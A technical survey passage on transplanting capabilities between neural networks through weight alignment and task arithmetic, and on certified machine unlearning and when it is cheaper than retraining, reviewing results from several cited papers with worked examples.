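The reply works best for edits whose consequences someone can list. For an edit to the Space Needle's location, the country, currency and time zone would cover most of what people ask. If an edit makes Obama Canadian, people will ask how he could have been president, and it is hard to write the right answer for the model to learn.

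## Can a capability be moved from one model to another through the weights?

Editing a model requires writing down the answers it should give, which is hard when an edit has many consequences. If another model already behaves as we want, we could try to take the behaviour from its weights instead. The obvious methods are to average the two models' weights, or to add to one model the change that fine-tuning made to the other. Both methods assume that weights in the same position have the same function in both models, which is almost never true of models trained separately.

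A network with one input x and two hidden neurons can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them. Swapping the two neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes x. Averaging the original and swapped networks weight by weight makes every weight 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

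This freedom to reorder hidden neurons is called permutation symmetry, and the number of equivalent orderings grows extremely fast with network size. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 for an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The ordering a training run ends up with depends only on its random choices, so before we can combine two separately trained networks, we have to work out which of their neurons correspond.

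### The alignment problem

Ainsworth and colleagues look for the reordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A, measured by the sum of squared differences. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so this is the same as making the two sets of weights overlap as much as possible. For networks with two hidden layers, and therefore three weight matrices each, the task is to choose permutation matrices P and Q that

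maximise ⟨A₁, PB₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, QB₂Pᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃Qᵀ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. P reorders the first hidden layer and Q the second.

With a single hidden layer, there is only one permutation to choose. Each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, has a fixed score, and we want the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. With two hidden layers, P and Q both act on the middle matrix, so the score for matching two neurons in one layer depends on how we match the neurons in the other.

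Ainsworth and colleagues state in a lemma that the problem is NP-hard for more than two weight matrices and has no polynomial-time constant-factor approximation scheme. They prove it by reduction from the quadratic assignment problem. In that problem, d factories must be placed on d sites to minimize the sum, over all pairs of factories, of the goods they exchange times the distance between their sites. Finding a clique of k vertices in a graph is a special case. Let the sites be the graph's vertices, with distance 0 between two sites if an edge joins them and 1 otherwise, and let k of the factories all trade with one another and the rest with nobody. A placement with a total of 0 then puts the k trading factories on a clique.

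The reduction writes the amounts of goods into the middle matrix of one network and the distances into that of the other. Large numbers on the diagonals force P and Q to be equal, and the best alignment then gives the cheapest placement. (The proof considers the middle matrix alone. That is enough, because the first and last matrices give no clue about which neurons match if, say, all their weights are equal.)

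The NP-hardness result is sound, but the claim about approximation is weaker than it looks. The proof in the appendix is meant to rule out only a polynomial-time scheme that can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, which would still allow an algorithm that is always within a factor of two. Even this doesn't clearly follow, because the numbers on the diagonals add a constant to the score that is far larger than the cost of any placement. An alignment within 1% of the best score could therefore correspond to a placement that is far from optimal.

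As with the earlier hardness proofs, the hard instances are artificial. The problem is easy when B is a copy of A with its neurons reordered. Matching neurons in the first hidden layer then have identical incoming weights, so we can read off their order and continue layer by layer. Networks from two training runs fall between these extremes, because their neurons are similar at best.

### Matching one layer at a time

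Choosing the order of the neurons in one layer is again a linear assignment problem if we hold the other layers fixed. The score for pairing neuron i of A with neuron j of B is the overlap of their incoming weights plus the overlap of their outgoing weights, given the current order of the neighbouring layers. The weight-matching algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues visits the layers in random order, solves this problem exactly for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It must eventually stop, because each change raises the total score and the number of orderings is finite. But it can stop at an ordering that could be improved only by changing more than one layer at once.

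On one graphics card, the algorithm took 3 seconds for the MLP with three hidden layers, 33 seconds for ResNet50, and a little over 3 minutes for a very wide ResNet20. In a handful of tests on scrambled copies, it recovered the exact permutation after three or four passes over the layers.

To test an alignment, researchers walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss, the error that training minimises, along the way. The loss barrier is

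max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are "linearly mode connected", and every weighted average of them works about as well as they do. After weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between MLPs trained on handwritten digits, or between sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ResNets of normal width still had a barrier between them. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in many more classes, matching removed 67% of the barrier between two ResNet50s, and their average classified 51% of the photographs correctly. An earlier method that makes a single pass through the layers reached 1.4%. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited their own algorithm to one pass, it reached only about 7%, so most of the gain seems to come from revising the matching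 of earlier layers after matching later ones.

Two other approaches to matching the networks' neurons need data. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond alike. Each layer can then be matched independently, so linear assignment solves the whole problem exactly in polynomial time. The NP-hardness therefore comes from one particular definition of a good match. The other approach trains the permutation to lower the loss of the averaged network directly. It gave the best results but was far slower.

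*Git Re-Basin* lists known failures, including narrow networks, networks early in training, learning rates that are too high or too low, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design leaves few permutations to choose from. Some pairs of networks have no good alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues show this by constructing two classifiers, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, that should answer "yes" when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. For inputs between −1 and 1, both compute exactly −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) and answer "yes" unless the result is negative. However, reordering the neurons cannot make their first hidden layers match, because one contains relu(1 − x₁) and relu(−x₂) while the other contains relu(x₁) and relu(1 + x₂).

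If we average these layers as they are, the weights on x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the output no longer depends on the input. If we first swap the two neurons in one of the networks, the averaged layer depends only on x₂ − x₁, from which we can't tell whether x₁ is negative. Reordering the second layer can't recover information lost in the first. Ainsworth and colleagues infer from this that alignment, where it works, does so because ordinary training favours solutions that can be connected.

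Another option is to train a network to do the aligning. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, built Deep-Align, which takes in the weights of two networks and outputs permutations to align them. The ideal permutations for real pairs are unknown because they are hard to find, so the team made some training pairs with known answers by permuting a network and adding noise. For real pairs, they trained Deep-Align by penalising the distance and the loss barrier between the aligned networks. The table shows the loss barriers they measured on CIFAR-10 classifiers, where lower is better.

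| Method | Small convolutional network | VGG11 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Weight matching | 0.66 | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| Deep-Align | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Deep-Align, then 1,000 steps of optimisation | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

On the two VGG networks, averaging worked less well after weight matching than with no alignment. Matching had still brought the weights closer together, because the algorithm starts from the unaligned order and accepts only changes that reduce the distance between them. Solving the NP-hard matching problem exactly might therefore not have helped either. Similarly, with minimal edits, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the harm it does.

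Deep-Align aligns a pair of networks in a single forward pass, but it first has to be trained on a collection of networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, training on about 100 networks was enough to match a slower method that optimises each pair from scratch.

Most of these tests join two networks that do the same task, so they provide little evidence about moving a capability. The experiment in *Git Re-Basin* closest to a transplant uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One network trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and a second network trained on the reverse proportions. Although both networks had seen every class, the results of merging them were rather modest. After weight matching, averaging their weights produced a network with a lower test loss than either, but it wasn't more accurate than both. It also did worse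 than a network trained on all the data, and worse than running both networks and combining their outputs.

### Task vectors

Transplantation is much easier if both models are fine-tuned copies of the same base. The copies start with their neurons in the same order, and a short round of fine-tuning rarely gives the neurons new roles. Frankle and colleagues had earlier found that if we train a network from scratch, copy it early in its training, and train the copies further with the data in different orders, they end up linearly connected. Fine-tuned copies are usually linearly connected too, though Ainsworth and colleagues cite a counterexample from 2022.

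With base weights θ₀ and fine-tuned weights θ_t, the task vector for task t is τ_t = θ_t − θ₀. Task arithmetic, a method by Ilharco and colleagues, builds a model for several tasks by adding the task vectors to the base with a scaling factor α:

θ = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T).

A transplant adds just one of these vectors to another fine-tuned model. Neither step requires training, although people usually choose α by trying several values on test examples.

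*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) explains why adding weight changes adds abilities by comparing task arithmetic with training on all the tasks together. The analysis assumes full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on the entire training set before each step, so one epoch (a pass through the data) is one step. After one epoch with learning rate η, the task vector is exactly −η∇L_t(θ₀), the negative gradient of the task's loss times the learning rate. The gradients of the task losses add up to the gradient of their sum, so adding the task vectors scaled by α gives the same weights as one step of joint training with learning rate αη.

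After more epochs the two procedures give different results, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap is of order η², where η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has a single weight θ that starts at 0, and its losses on two tasks are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the first task takes θ to 0.1 and one step on the second takes it to 0.3. These add up to 0.4, the same value that one step of joint training reaches. After two steps the task vectors are 0.19 and 0.57, which add up to 0.76, but joint training reaches 0.72. The joint run's second step is smaller than the two separate second steps combined because its gradient reflects the progress already made on both tasks, while each separate run's gradient reflects progress on only one.

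If we let all three runs finish, the task vectors are 1 and 3. Their sum, 4, overshoots the joint optimum of 2, so we need to scale the sum by α = ½. A single factor corrects the error completely here because the two losses have the same curvature, but it generally won't with real tasks.

The exact result covers a single step of gradient descent, where it is nearly true by definition. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches, and Zhou and colleagues also note that the result isn't exact for Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the gradient. The case for applying it in practice therefore rests on their experiments with seven image-classification datasets. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient size, and the gradients of the first five epochs pointed in much the same direction as the first epoch's gradient (cosine similarity above 0.8). Merging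 models after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

The gradient view also suggests when a task vector should work on a different base model. The right step at the new base would be the gradient computed there. The old gradient is a good substitute if the two sets of weights are close together and the loss doesn't curve much between them, as might be true of two successive versions of one model. If the bases come from separate training runs, we have no reason to expect the old gradient to point in a useful direction.

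### Subtracting a task vector

People also subtract task vectors to remove a capability. Since τ_t is roughly a step that lowers the task's loss, θ₀ − ατ_t raises the loss and makes the model worse at the task. To build the vector, we first have to train a copy of the model to be better at the task we want to remove. We also don't know in advance how large α should be, because increasing the loss has no natural stopping point and the right value depends on how much damage to other abilities is acceptable.

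Subtraction can also serve as data unlearning, but it is exact only if the model's last round of training used only the forget set. Subtracting that round's task vector then restores the earlier weights, which are the retraining target, though a backup of those weights would do the same. If training has continued since, the result is only approximate. In the example above, a step on the first task followed by a step on the second takes the weight from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.39. Subtracting the first task vector leaves 0.29, whereas training on the second task alone would have given 0.3. The results differ because the second step started from 0.1 rather than 0.

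The error is small here because there are only two small steps. Later training on a large model takes many thousands of steps, and each step depends on the ones before it.

### When capabilities don't combine

Models fine-tuned from the same base don't always merge well. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of each of several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and merged the copies with five methods. The merged models stayed accurate on some tasks but did much worse on others. When the copies of Qwen2.5-14B were averaged, accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it fell from 88.7% to 62.4%, and on WNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows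 from another, it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%.

WNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the skill would score around 50%. A score of 12.7% means that the merged model was systematically wrong, or that it answered in a form the test didn't accept. On QQP, several merged models of different sizes, made with different methods, scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question. So at least some of the collapse may be a fault in how the merged models answer, rather than a loss of what the fine-tuned copies had learned.

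In a larger test, Cao and colleagues randomly drew 25 groups of eight fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from a public collection and merged each group into one model. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30% from its original level. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original level on every task.

The paper concludes that the choice of tasks matters and the choice of method hardly does. An analysis of variance strongly supports the claim about tasks, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶ for the effect of the task on GLUE. The p-value for the method was 0.575, but that doesn't show that the method has no effect. The paper's own table shows a large difference between methods on Llama-3.2-3B, where DARE, which randomly drops most of each task vector, lost 57% of the performance on average, while the other four lost between 17% and 22%.

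To find out what makes tasks incompatible, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B copies. Merging methods commonly try to reduce conflicts between weights, such as one task vector raising a weight that another lowers. Four measures of such conflicts did not correlate significantly with the loss from merging. The distance between the models' hidden states (the values in their last layer on the same inputs) correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE. Measuring this distance takes only five examples per task. In one group of eight, replacing the task identified by this measure cut the worst loss from 70.8% to less than 20%.

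They also prove a lower bound. Let h(x; θ) be the hidden state on input x, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two of the fine-tuned models, where the squared distance is the average of ‖h(x; θ_i) − h(x; θ_j)‖² over inputs x. Then for any merged model θ,

max over i of the average of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ_i)‖² ≥ ¼Δ².

This follows from the triangle inequality. If two towns are 100 km apart, every place is at least 50 km from at least one of them. Squaring this factor of one half gives the quarter.

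Under an extra assumption, the theorem also guarantees that some weighted average of the models achieves at most d/(2(d + 1)) · Δ², where d is the dimension of the hidden state. (The paper's introduction gives this quantity as the lower bound, but in the theorem it is an upper bound.) For two models, the midpoint achieves ¼Δ². For three equidistant models, the best point is the centre of the triangle, which gives ⅓Δ², so the lower bound isn't always attainable.

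It isn't clear that the bound explains the collapse. The triangle inequality holds for any network, including one trained from scratch on all eight tasks, which would presumably do well. The bound also requires the merged model to imitate every fine-tuned model on the same inputs, but a user only needs it to imitate the sentiment model on film reviews and the WNLI model on WNLI questions. A model that did this perfectly could still be far from each of them on average. The upper bound also assumes that every weighted average of the models reaches the same low training loss, in which case there would be no collapse to explain. The measured correlation supports the claim that distant hidden states cause trouble better than the theorem does.

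### Bases trained separately

Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, tested whether alignment could extend task vectors to models with different bases. They trained two VGG16 image classifiers on ImageNet from different random starts and fine-tuned copies of both on tasks such as recognising satellite images, food and tissue samples. They then aligned the two bases by weight matching, applied the same permutation to the fine-tuned copies, averaged the bases, and added the task vectors. Each merge took half of its fine-tuned models from each base.

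The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy, averaged over tasks. The first four rows use plain task arithmetic. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that classifies images, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet, with 14 million photographs instead of 1.2 million.

| What the models share | 4 tasks | 12 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One base, ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k | 95.8% | 89.4% |
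| One base, ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 62.9% | 32.5% |
| One base, VGG16 | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| Two aligned VGG16 bases | 45.8% | 30.2% |
| Two aligned VGG16 bases, with corrected activations | 85.9% | 70.2% |
| Two aligned VGG16 bases, with corrected activations and masks | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Alignment alone isn't enough. With four tasks, the merged model kept less than half of the original accuracy, and only 19% on its worst task.

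The first two rows differ more from each other than the third and fourth do, so the quality of the base can matter more than whether the models share a base. Sharma and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the weaker base tend to leave its neighbourhood. The error rises before it falls along the straight line from that base to a fine-tuned copy, but this didn't happen with the stronger base. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning had gone too far for the task vector to resemble a gradient at the base.

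Sharma and colleagues attribute part of the failure with two bases to "variance collapse". If two neurons that are supposed to match are in fact uncorrelated, their average has only half the variance of either, because the highs of one often coincide with the lows of the other. In the merged network, the variance shrank further with each layer compared with the fine-tuned networks, so the last layers received a much weaker signal than they had learned to use.

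Their remedy, TACT, rescales and shifts the values in each layer until their mean and variance match those of the model fine-tuned for the current task. This raised the four-task result from 45.8% to 85.9%. That is higher than the 73.0% that plain task arithmetic achieved with a shared base, but the same correction raises the shared-base result to 91.0%. Retraining only the final classification layer helped much less.

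The correction has to be specific to each task. An older method, REPAIR, applies a single correction based on a mixture of data from all the tasks. When the weights were simply averaged, REPAIR raised the result for four tasks from 43% to 56% but lowered the result for twelve tasks from 30% to 7%.

TACT therefore isn't a pure transplant. It needs the fine-tuned models and data from each task to measure the means and variances. Users of the merged model also have to specify which task an input belongs to, so that the program can apply the right correction and attach the right classification layer, which Sharma and colleagues take unchanged from the fine-tuned model. The masks in the table's last row are even further from a pure transplant. Each task has its own mask, which stores one bit per weight to mark whether that entry of the merged task vector is kept or set to zero.

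Activation matching and Deep-Align's training also use extra data. Even the 51% result on ImageNet used a pass over data after the merge to recompute the averages that some of ResNet50's layers use to normalise their inputs. Of the methods in this section, only weight matching and task arithmetic work from the weights alone, and someone still has to choose α for task arithmetic.

With more than two bases, the alignments must also be consistent with each other. If we align A with B, B with C, and C with A separately, a neuron followed through all three alignments may not map back to itself. Sharma and colleagues limit their experiments to two bases because nobody has established that one permutation per network can connect several networks at once. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, presents an algorithm that makes the alignments consistent by mapping all the networks to a common ordering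 of neurons, without using any one network as the reference. He applies it to networks trained on the same task, so it removes only one obstacle to combining capabilities from many bases.

Many of these difficulties disappear if the combined model may be larger. We could keep both networks whole, run whichever one suits the input, and lose nothing, much as REASSURE avoids the hardness of repair by adding neurons. The networks would not need to be aligned or even share an architecture, but we would need twice the storage and some way of deciding which network should answer. TACT's corrections and masks are a compromise between this and a true merge, since they keep some of each fine-tuned model separate and require the user to name the task.

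## When is removing training data cheaper than retraining?

Subtracting a task vector restores the retraining target exactly only if the forget set came last in training. For other deletions, we need to measure how close the result is to the target, and then ask whether getting that close takes less computation than retraining.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that the models they produce have nearly the same probability distribution as retrained ones. In the usual definition, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

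P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped.

Suppose we receive a model and think it equally likely that the developer produced it by unlearning or by retraining. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, studying the weights can make us at most 52.5% sure of either answer. The limit rises to 73% for ε = 1 and to 99.995% for ε = 10, which is almost no guarantee. The δ term, often around 10⁻⁵, allows for rare outcomes that exceed these limits.

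The definition does not require the model to perform well. A program that ignores the data and always outputs the same useless weights satisfies it with ε = δ = 0, so researchers also bound the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any weights achieve. The reference model can also differ from an ordinary retrained model. Most certified methods finish by adding noise to the weights, and the proofs compare the result with a retrained model plus the same kind of noise.

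### Retraining a twentieth of the data

Developers can reduce the work of deleting data by planning for it before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains it. With 20 equal shards, this uses about a twentieth of the data. Removal is exact, with ε = δ = 0, because the other 19 models were not trained on the example.

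SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the weights before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer restarts from the last save made before that example was added. If every stage trains on all the slices added so far for the same number of passes, deleting a random example means redoing about two thirds of the shard's training on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this reduces the computation from 5% of full retraining to about 3.4%, but requires storing 1,000 sets of weights.

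The speed-up shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. The table shows the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues measured with 20 shards and 50 slices, and the expected share of shards affected if requests fall at random.

| Data | Requests | Shards hit | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | under 2 points |
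| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

Sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. With 20 shards that is 60 requests, which would hit about 95% of them.

The loss on ImageNet is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Starting each shard's model from one pre-trained on other data reduced the loss to about 2 points, but SISA then can't delete anything from the pre-training data. SISA also can't remove data from a model already trained in the ordinary way.

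### A correcting step, then noise

For a model that already exists, most certified methods start from its weights, move them close to the retraining target, and add random noise to hide the remaining difference. The theory mostly covers strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. One example is the loss for logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, called the optimum, so the retraining target is the optimum for the retain set.

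The simplest model of this kind is an average, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. Suppose ten numbers have an average of 5 and we want to delete one of them, a 14. Each number pulls the average towards itself in proportion to its distance, and at 5 the pulls cancel. The 14 pulls upwards by 9, so the other nine together pull downwards by 9. Deleting the 14 therefore lowers the average by 9/9 = 1, to 4.

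Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, use the same cancellation for general losses. It leads to the correction

θ_new = θ_old + H⁻¹∇ℓ_f(θ_old),

where ℓ_f is the total loss on the forget set and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on the retain set, which describes its curvature. In the example, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 9. This is a Newton step. It is exact for squared loss, where the curvature is the same everywhere, and approximate for other losses.

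The forget set supplies the direction of the correction, and the retain set is needed only for the curvature. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate H from a random subsample of the retain set. For squared loss, they prove that this is minimax optimal, meaning that no method given only the old weights, the forget set and the subsample has a better worst-case error rate. The error beyond what is unavoidable depends on the share of the data deleted and on how differently the forget set behaves from the rest. But the proof assumes that the model has far fewer weights than the forget set has examples, so it doesn't cover deleting one person's record. Xie and colleagues also aim to correct the influence of bad data rather than hide that the data was used, so they give no (ε, δ) guarantee.

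Such a guarantee requires noise. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, take one or more Newton-type steps until the weights are within a distance r of the retraining target, then add normally distributed noise of scale

σ = (r/ε) · 2√(2 ln(2/δ)).

This formula applies when δ is small and ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 20r. The noise affects every weight, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, the noise moves the model about 2,000 times the distance it has to hide. To limit the damage, Doikov and Koloskova add less noise in directions where the retained examples vary a lot, because changes there affect the predictions most.

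The correction therefore has to be about 2,000 times more precise than the final accuracy we want. This is feasible for a smooth, strongly convex loss, because each pass of gradient descent over the data reduces the distance to the optimum by a constant factor. If each pass halves the distance, the extra precision takes 11 more passes.

### How much a head start is worth

Unlearning can be faster than retraining because it starts from weights close to those that retraining would produce. Doikov and Koloskova prove that, with a penalty on squared weights, the distance between the optima before and after deletion is at most γπ/μ. Here γ is the share of the data deleted, and π measures roughly how badly the retrained model predicts the deleted examples. If the model can learn the same things from the remaining data, π is small and the optimum hardly moves.

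How much work this head start saves depends on how fast the algorithm converges. Suppose again that each pass halves the distance to the optimum, and that we want to end within 0.0001 of it. Retraining from a distance of 1 takes 14 passes and unlearning from a distance of 0.01 takes 7, so starting 100 times closer saves only half the work.

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, derive this logarithmic behaviour for gradient descent followed by noise. With n examples, d weights, an allowed error α and a distance D between the old and new optima, their unlearning time grows as

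nd · log(1 + dD²/(αε)).

The formula for training is similar but uses the distance from the starting weights in place of D. Closeness is measured by Rényi divergence, a relative of the (ε, δ) definition. If the deleted examples come from the same distribution as the rest, the method can remove about n√α of them while keeping the error near α. For α = 0.0001, that is about 1% of the dataset, however many weights the model has.

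A single unusual example can remove the advantage of starting from the trained model. If 999 numbers are close to 0 and one is 1,000,000, their average is about 1,000. Once the outlier is deleted, gradient descent that halves the distance on each pass needs 20 passes to get from 1,000 to within 0.001 of the new average, while retraining from 0 would start almost at the answer. Allouah and colleagues prove that deleting one example can move the optimum any distance, so unlearning can take longer than retraining. An attacker could plant such examples and later ask the developer to delete them.

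One proposal is to change how the model is trained in the first place. At each training step, the method sorts the examples' gradients separately for every weight, discards the f largest and f smallest values, and averages the rest. This limits the influence of up to f outliers on the trained model, and the unlearning time no longer depends on what the deleted examples look like. In tests on linear regression with 1,000 examples, unlearning after ordinary training could take ten times as long as after this robust training. The developer has to choose f in advance, and the proof holds only if f is at most a third of the dataset, or less if the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

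Newton steps reduce the number of iterations further. In Doikov and Koloskova's bounds for linear models, the number of gradient steps is a logarithm multiplied by ‖A‖²/μ, where ‖A‖ measures the size of the retained data, and this factor can be very large. The number of Newton steps is proportional to

M√(γπ/μ) + log(γπ/(μr)),

where r is again the final distance, the π in this bound refers to the old model's predictions, and M measures how far the loss is from quadratic. M is 0 for squared loss and 1 for logistic loss. The bounds assume that the old model is at its exact optimum, which Doikov and Koloskova say can be relaxed.

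A method that takes fewer steps isn't always faster, because each step can take longer. For n training examples and d weights, Allouah and colleagues give the running time of an earlier Newton method as nd² + d^2.38, compared with nd for one pass of gradient descent. With 1,000 weights, a Newton step takes roughly as long as 1,000 gradient passes.

### When no method can save much

These bounds show what particular algorithms can achieve. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) defines the unlearning complexity ratio to study what the best possible algorithm can achieve. The ratio is the number of gradient steps the best unlearning method needs on its hardest problem, divided by the number the best retraining method needs on its hardest problem. Each step uses one example, and both methods must reach the same excess risk e.

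Suppose the loss on each example is strongly convex with constant μ and has a gradient of length at most L, but is not necessarily smooth. Convergence is then much slower than in the smooth case. Retraining to error e takes a number of steps proportional to e₀/e, where e₀ = L²/(8μ) is an error that even an untrained model achieves, so halving e doubles the number of steps. Starting closer to the optimum also helps more than in the smooth case. From distance R, the unlearning method needs at most about (LR/e)² steps, so starting 100 times closer lowers this bound by a factor of 10,000.

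Let r be the share of the data to delete, and let κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which grows as the guarantee gets stricter. For small r, they prove three results:

- If e is at least r(r + κ√d)e₀, the ratio is 0. Adding noise to the old weights is enough.
- The ratio is at most a constant times r²(1 + dκ²)e₀/e. Adding noise and then fine-tuning on the retain set achieves this.
- If e is below a constant times r²(1 + κ²)e₀, the ratio is at least some positive constant.

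Suppose we want to delete 100 examples out of a million from a model with 1,000 weights, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If we ignore the unspecified constants, the results give:

| Target error, as a share of e₀ | Cost of unlearning |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1.5% | None beyond adding noise |
| 0.023% to 1.5% | A fraction of retraining, at most about 0.023% divided by the target |
| 0.000025% to 0.023% | Unknown |
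| Below 0.000025% | At least a constant fraction of retraining |

The unknown range exists because the upper bound depends on the number of weights and the lower bound doesn't. Van Waerebeke and colleagues call the last regime "inefficient", but unlearning there could still take a constant fraction of the computation needed for retraining, such as a half or a tenth. The theorem only rules out savings that keep growing as the deletion gets smaller or the target gets stricter.

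They take a target error of around 1/n, a typical gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. With κ = 1, deleting one example takes about d/n as much computation as retraining, and the saving disappears at about √(n/d) examples. For our million examples and 1,000 weights, one deletion takes a thousandth of the computation of retraining, but the bound doesn't guarantee a saving beyond about 32 deletions. If the model has more weights than training examples, the bound doesn't guarantee a saving even for one deletion. Van Waerebeke and colleagues describe κ = 1 as an average budget, but with δ = 10⁻⁵ it corresponds to ε = 4.8, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 127. A stricter ε would reduce the guaranteed saving.

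They also tested noise and fine-tuning on small images of digits, deleting 1% of the data, and found all three regimes. In that experiment, they set the noise using the true distance between the old and new optima, which a developer wouldn't know without retraining.

The lower bound covers only first-order methods that start from the exact old optimum and don't use the forget set. Newton methods could in principle beat it, and so could methods that use the forget set. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) takes the second approach.

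### Can unlearning be more accurate than retraining?

Retraining throws away the deleted examples, so a method that is allowed an ε above 0 might use what the old model learned from them to get a more accurate result. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, work out how much this can help if computing time doesn't matter. After deleting up to m of n examples, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is of order

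1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The 1/n term is the ordinary error from learning from a finite sample. The other term exists because the person requesting deletions may choose which examples to remove. For example, removing the richest 1% from an income survey biases the remaining sample. Retraining has an error of order 1/n + (m/n)², so it is optimal up to a factor that depends on the loss, unless ε is large compared with d, the number of weights.

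With d = 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.998, so there is almost nothing to gain over retraining. At ε = 1,000 the factor is 0.14, but a guarantee that weak has no practical meaning. When ε is much larger than d, the algorithm that achieves the bound usually returns a model very close to the old one, which still reflects the deleted examples. The algorithm also retrains on the retain set, so it saves no time.

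The result still gives fast methods a standard to meet. The table uses rates from Regehr and colleagues for a million examples, 1,000 weights and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. Differential privacy means training from the start with enough noise to hide any m examples, so deleting them requires no update.

| Method | Excess risk | 100 deletions | 10,000 deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
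| Differential privacy | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient descent from the old weights, then noise | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| One Newton step, then noise | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent from the old weights is as accurate as retraining and somewhat faster. Regehr and colleagues found a mistake in Allouah and colleagues' accuracy analysis, so the method's rate comes from a corrected proof. The correction doesn't change the order of the number of examples the method can delete. A single Newton step is accurate enough for small deletions, but large ones leave a bigger difference from the retrained model, so they need more noise.

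### Deep networks

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind almost all these bounds. Their losses aren't convex, so there is no single optimum, and two training runs on the same data can end with very different weights. So we can't calculate from the number of deleted examples how far the old weights are from a retrained model's, or how much noise would hide the difference.

One response is to use a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. Noisy fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Koloskova and colleagues, first scales the weight vector down if it exceeds a maximum length. It then fine-tunes on the retain set, limiting the length of each gradient and adding noise to every weight at every step. The proof covers any architecture and any loss because any two starting points within the maximum length lead to similar distributions of final weights.

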